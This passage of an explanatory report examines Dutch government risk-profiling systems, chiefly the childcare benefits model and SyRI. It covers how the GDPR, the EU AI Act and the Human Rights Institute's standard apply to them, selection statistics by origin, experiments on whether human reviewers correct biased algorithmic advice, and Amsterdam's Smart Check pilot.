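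The Hague court had already held that a risk report significantly affected the person. The second half of the test, whether the decision was solely automated, is harder to apply to SyRI because it depends on what the inspectorate's analysts did. If they passed on nearly every hit, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the computer's score was the real decision. The score was not the real decision if they rejected many hits for good reasons, but the Hague judgment does not give the share they rejected.

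It is doubtful that authorities now meet the regulator's conditions. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 Dutch public service bodies, received 36 complete responses, and held group interviews with eleven organisations. Based on the interviews, the ban in Article 22 did not seem to apply to the tools described, but the researchers did not examine the tools. Some organisations were still working out which tools they had. The organisations had generally not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when developing and managing their tools. Many also saw no connection between selecting a file and assessing it, because they believed that officials treat a selected file like any other. The study did not test whether officials do this.

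In a letter of August 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR and other rules (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The GDPR had by then been in effect for more than seven years.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes certain systems as high-risk, including those that public bodies use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The designers of such a system must make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and interpret, disregard or override its output. The public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and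 authority.

A public authority must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Someone adversely affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. On that timetable, they do not yet apply in December 2026. The Act sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use when the duties start.

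The childcare model would probably count as AI under the Act, because the office trained it on examples. It is less clearly high-risk, because it picked applications for officials to check and did not determine eligibility, and the Act's description of benefit systems does not mention selection. A court could still decide that such a check is part of evaluating eligibility. The oversight duties would then apply from the moment of selection, and the office could no longer withhold information about the score from reviewers. The right to an explanation is narrower. A parent who lost the benefit after a check could use it, but one who was paid in full after a six-week wait might not be able to.

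SyRI might fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree with indicators fixed in advance. If that was true, the Act's duties on human oversight would not apply to it.

### A standard that also covers human selection

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) standard, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), treats risk profiling as a question of discrimination rather than technology. It covers any use of general criteria to choose people for checks when there is no concrete evidence against them. The selection may be based on an algorithm, a written instruction, an official's intuition or a decision to send inspectors to a particular district.

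Being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage, even if the person never notices it and it has no consequences. Using race or ethnic origin as a general risk factor is always forbidden. Neutral-looking criteria that put more people from a protected group under scrutiny are lawful only if the authority can show that they serve a legitimate aim, are effective and necessary, and do not cause disproportionate harm. The institute lists criteria that often correlate with a migration background, including low income, family composition and neighbourhood. The childcare model used indicators similar to the first two, and SyRI's projects selected by neighbourhood before the computer had scored anyone.

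The standard covers selection more fully than any of the other rules. It would apply to both systems and to the manual searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants, which the AI Act would not cover. But it is the institute's interpretation of existing law and is not itself binding.

The institute also states that fully automated profiling without human intervention is forbidden. In the government's response, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), the interior minister called this a tightening of the standard and wrote that no form of such profiling can be justified. This ban is stricter than the GDPR, which has exceptions, and the privacy regulator's position that Article 22 forbids only automatically attaching serious consequences to profiling, not profiling itself.

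Whether the ban applies to the two Dutch systems depends on when a human must be involved. If an official must take part in the selection, the childcare model was unlawful every month it ran. If a check afterwards is enough, the ban would not apply to either system, because both had a human in the process. The institute does not settle this clearly, but it does say that an authority may not let a self-learning model apply criteria that nobody consciously chose and evaluated. An authority also cannot justify a selection that it cannot explain or reconstruct.

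### "Super SyRI"

Soon after the judgment, the government proposed a law on data-sharing partnerships, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden. Critics called it "Super SyRI" because it gave groups of public authorities, some with private partners, a legal basis to combine and analyse data on a large scale. After years of criticism and several amendments, the Senate passed it in June 2024, and it took effect in March 2025.

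The law is aimed at partnerships against financial fraud, money laundering and organised crime, and at those handling complex care and safety cases. It was not written for benefit checks, so it would have governed neither the childcare model nor SyRI's neighbourhood projects. The critics worried that it could be extended, because the version before the Senate in 2021 allowed the government to add partnerships in other fields, including social welfare, by decree. Appelman and colleagues argued that this was hard to reconcile with the SyRI judgment, which gave the state a special responsibility to strike the right balance when it uses new technology. If a framework law leaves the details to later decrees, parliament has no chance to debate each system before it starts. Parliament had that chance with SyRI, but according to OpenGlobalRights the bill passed without meaningful debate, and several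 members had trouble remembering their part in it when a newspaper later asked them.

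## What statistics and experiments show about selection and human review

The scorecards list the indicators in the risk classification model, but not the people it selected. In September 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published figures on those people, drawn from the tax authority's systems. Dozens of parents had complained to the institute that the Benefits Office had discriminated against them because of their origin, but they had little chance of proving it. According to the institute's summary of its study, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the office's decisions did not mention whether origin had played a part. A judge reviewing such a decision looks mainly at its written grounds, not at how the office selected the parent.

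### Whom the office selected

The full study by the institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022), *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, covers everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) or 2018 (664,036). It does not cover the years in between, although the government's reply describes it as a study of 2014–2018.

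The institute counted recipients as being of foreign origin if they had no Dutch nationality, had another nationality besides Dutch, or had moved to the Netherlands after 1 January 1989. It counted everyone else as being of Dutch origin. This division is rough because it counts someone who arrived in 1990 and soon became Dutch as being of foreign origin, but not someone born in Rotterdam to Surinamese parents who has only Dutch nationality.

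For each step, the institute compared the percentage of each group that the step affected. A chi-square test showed that the differences were almost certainly not due to chance. With more than half a million people in the data, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. The institute measured it with an odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of being affected by the other's. A group's odds are the number of people affected divided by the number not affected.

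| Step | 2014: Dutch origin | 2014: foreign origin | Odds ratio 2014 | Odds ratio 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| High-benefit rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| CAF fraud investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.1 | ended |
| Intent label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Blacklist (FSV) | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.3 | 3.9 |

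The widely quoted "eight times" refers to the model's selection of parents for a check in 2014. It does not mean that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to lose their benefit or be accused of fraud. The model selected less than 3% of recipients of foreign origin that year.

The largest gap was in the CAF investigations, where officials followed up tips about childminding agencies. The high-benefit rule also produced a large gap, although it selected applications only for their large amounts. Since the poorest parents received the highest benefit, differences in income may explain much of that gap, and perhaps part of the model's gap.

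In 2014 the model selected 1.43% of dual nationals, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch origin. The citizenship indicator cannot explain this, because it classed dual nationals as Dutch. Other indicators must have raised their scores, so removing citizenship from the model would not have made selection equal.

The figures for the last two steps are less reliable. Officials recorded the intent label in free text, so the institute had to search their notes for it and may have missed some labels or counted others wrongly. In a later sample, 94% of the labels were unjustified. For the blacklist, the institute knew only whether a recipient had ever been on it, not whether childcare benefit was the reason.

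### Why the burden of proof shifted

Under European case law, statistics can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination if a neutral-looking practice affects a considerably larger share of one group. A smaller gap is enough if it persists over time. Neither standard requires proof that an official meant to discriminate. The model, the high-benefit rule and CAF met the first standard, and the checks before the final award met the second.

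Once the presumption exists, the Benefits Office has to rebut it by showing that something unrelated to origin caused the gap or that the practice was objectively justified. The institute applied the presumption to every individual complaint before it. It also classed the gap as a difference by race, which includes descent under Dutch equal treatment law. The privacy regulator, by contrast, had found discrimination only by nationality.

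The presumption determines who must prove what, but it does not identify the cause of the gap. The institute did not investigate causes beyond a rough test of whether the type of childcare, the applicant's sex or the number of children could explain it. The gap remained in every subgroup. But the test combined all forms of checking, most of which had nothing to do with the model, and it did not compare parents with the same income.

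To isolate the effect of the citizenship indicator, a researcher would have to rescore the old applications without it and see which ones were no longer selected. Measuring how much debt the model caused would require a different comparison, such as between parents who scored just high enough to be checked and similar parents who scored just below that threshold.

In November 2022, the Dutch Ministry of Finance replied that the Benefits Office held no data on ethnicity or origin, had therefore not selected people on that basis, and could not reproduce the analysis. The ministry was responding to an accusation of direct discrimination, which the study had not measured, and an office can discriminate indirectly without knowing anyone's origin. The tax authority had itself supplied the nationality data and registration dates and had reviewed the institute's code.

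The ministry also doubted whether the study had accounted enough for the demographic make-up of benefit recipients. Differences in group size cannot explain the gaps, because the study compared percentages within each group. Differences in income or household might explain them, but it was up to the office to show this. In May the government had already acknowledged institutional racism in this part of the office's work, and it promised to follow the institute's rulings on the 70 individual complaints, although they are not binding.

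### The origin of the victims

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, studied 10,265 families whom the redress organisation had recognised as victims. *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (Azarkan and Van Rij, 2022) records an exchange about the results between Azarkan, a member of parliament, and Van Rij, a state secretary. Azarkan said that 70% of victims had a migrant background. Compared with Dutch people without a migrant background, Caribbean Dutch people were 32 times as likely to be victims, Surinamese Dutch people 22 times, Turkish Dutch people 8 times and Moroccan Dutch people 6 times. The figure of eight for Turkish Dutch people is unrelated to the model's figure of eight.

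Caribbean Dutch people are Dutch citizens, and most Surinamese Dutch people have only Dutch nationality. The citizenship indicator gave them no extra points, yet they were the worst affected. Van Rij, the state secretary, said that nobody had analysed why some backgrounds were more common than others, but he mentioned that several CAF investigations had concerned childminding agencies whose owners or customers had one of these backgrounds. Many victims were also single parents or had low incomes. The number of genuine victims is disputed, so these ratios describe the people whom the redress organisation had recognised by 2022.

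Van Rij also reported that, of the 74,288 people the model had selected, 4,477 (6%) had been recognised as victims of the affair by September 2022. Only a limited share of those selected had applied for redress. Being in both groups also does not prove that the model's selection led to the harm, since the office could have checked the same parent for another reason.

The total of 74,288 is hard to reconcile with the figure staff gave the privacy regulator, 100 applications a month, or about 9,100 between 2013 and July 2020. The total may include applicants for other benefits, but the institute's figures for childcare benefit alone imply that the model marked more than 2,500 people as high-risk in 2014, at least twice as many as the staff's figure allows. Although officials may not have checked all of them, the estimate of 3,100 selections while the citizenship indicator was in use, which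 relies on the staff's figure, is probably too low.

### How past checks can distort a model

A model trained on past checks can predict whom officials used to suspect instead of who makes mistakes. The following example illustrates this without using the Benefits Office's data.

Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and 10% of the applications in each group are faulty. The office checks a random 1% of group A's applications (100) and finds 10 faulty ones. It checks a random 8% of group B's (800) and finds 80. It then trains a model on all 20,000 applications, counting the unchecked ones as correct. The fault rate in these data is 0.1% for group A and 0.8% for group B, so the model rates group B as eight times as risky, even though the true rates are equal.

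The mistake can then reinforce itself. If the office uses the new scores to direct all 900 checks at group B, it will find about 90 faults there and none in group A. The next round of training will make group B look even worse. This can continue without anyone at the office being prejudiced, and officials will notice nothing odd because they still find a fault in one file out of ten.

In this example, the office could discover the error by dividing each group's faults by its number of checks, which gives 10% for both. This works only because the office chose files at random within each group. Real offices tend to check the most suspicious files, so they need a separate random sample that ignores the scores. If officials checked 500 random files from each group, they would find about 50 faults in each. If group B really were eight times as risky, with a fault rate of 10%, they would find only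 about six in group A.

Random checks still give misleading results if officials apply different standards to the two groups, for instance by excusing a late payment in one and recording it as a fault in the other. Experiments can test whether reviewers do this.

### Do reviewers correct a biased score?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other information. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others were told it came from a human expert.

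In the first study, of 605 citizens, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than an expert's. The second, of 904 citizens, confirmed this and varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It ran shortly after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the civil servants may also have known which answer looked good. Either way, the result is weak evidence about how officials behaved in 2014.

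Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust.

A larger experiment tested more directly whether reviewers correct discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

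Researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory ones also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from a fair model, advice from a discriminatory model, or no advice, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the discriminatory model could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's score. The professionals therefore knew much more about the advice than officials at the Benefits Office did.

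The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without any advice, they had favoured women, but with the discriminatory model they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Their own preferences influenced their choices just as much with a model as without one. They often rejected the advice, but they were no more likely to reject it when it was discriminatory. An authority therefore cannot show that its oversight works by showing that its officials often overrule the computer.

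Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment agreed with the computer much more closely. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose three people to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. They chose first without advice, and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice from a simulated AI. Without advice or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI in up to 90% of cases. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

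The gap between 55% and 90% may come from the different tasks. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study could see differences in education, income and interview scores, so they had other grounds for choosing. The Washington participants had to choose between equally good candidates, so the advice could easily sway them. If so, a biased score is most dangerous when a reviewer has little else in the file to go on.

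Most of this evidence comes from hiring and lending, and there is little of it even in those fields. Kaya and Bogers write in a 2026 paper on recruitment that few studies have compared the fairness of humans, AI and the two combined.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2021 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a risk model that selected social assistance applications for further investigation, and tested it on real applicants. According to the city, the model used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and an employee of the enforcement department checked the applications it selected. The city also tested the model for bias on characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth.

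Amsterdam's safeguards for its welfare model went well beyond those for the childcare model. Mark's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the city consulted stakeholders, left out sensitive characteristics, and used a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The first version was still biased against migrants and men. The city then gave some past cases more weight than others in the training data and tried the model on live applications. By Mark's account, it was now biased against Dutch nationals and women instead.

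The Rainforest Journalism Fund, in its outline of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *Trouw* and MIT Technology Review, confirms that a bias against women remained in the Smart Check pilot and that the city scrapped the system as a result. The pilot also showed that the system was ineffective.

The employee's check could not solve this problem, because it came after the model had selected which applications to check. The city found the bias by comparing how the model treated different groups in practice. Correcting a model's results on old cases does not guarantee equal treatment in new ones. The training data may have contributed to the bias, because Smart Check learned from which applications had "required further investigation", and that depended partly on whom officials had investigated in the past.

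### Hypothetical cases and real debts

Both the statistics and the experiments show that bias can occur without an algorithm. Tips and investigations by officials produced a larger gap by origin in the CAF cases than the model did, and Dutch citizens applied a stereotype to a human expert's advice as readily as to a computer's. Civil servants showed no selective adherence in the experiment, yet the Benefits Office's records contain large gaps by origin. These findings can both be true, because officials who treat every file alike will still produce unequal results if tips, income rules or a model bring them more files from one group.

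The experiments also leave out most of the conditions officials worked under. Participants had no backlog and no minister demanding results, and no family could lose its home because of a wrong answer. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. According to Van Rij, the Benefits Office often focused on preventing abuse, and officials applied the rules strictly in manual reviews until October 2019.

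The researchers varied the advice and the people it concerned, but not the penalty for a mistake, so their results cannot show how much harm even an unbiased reviewer would have done under full recovery.
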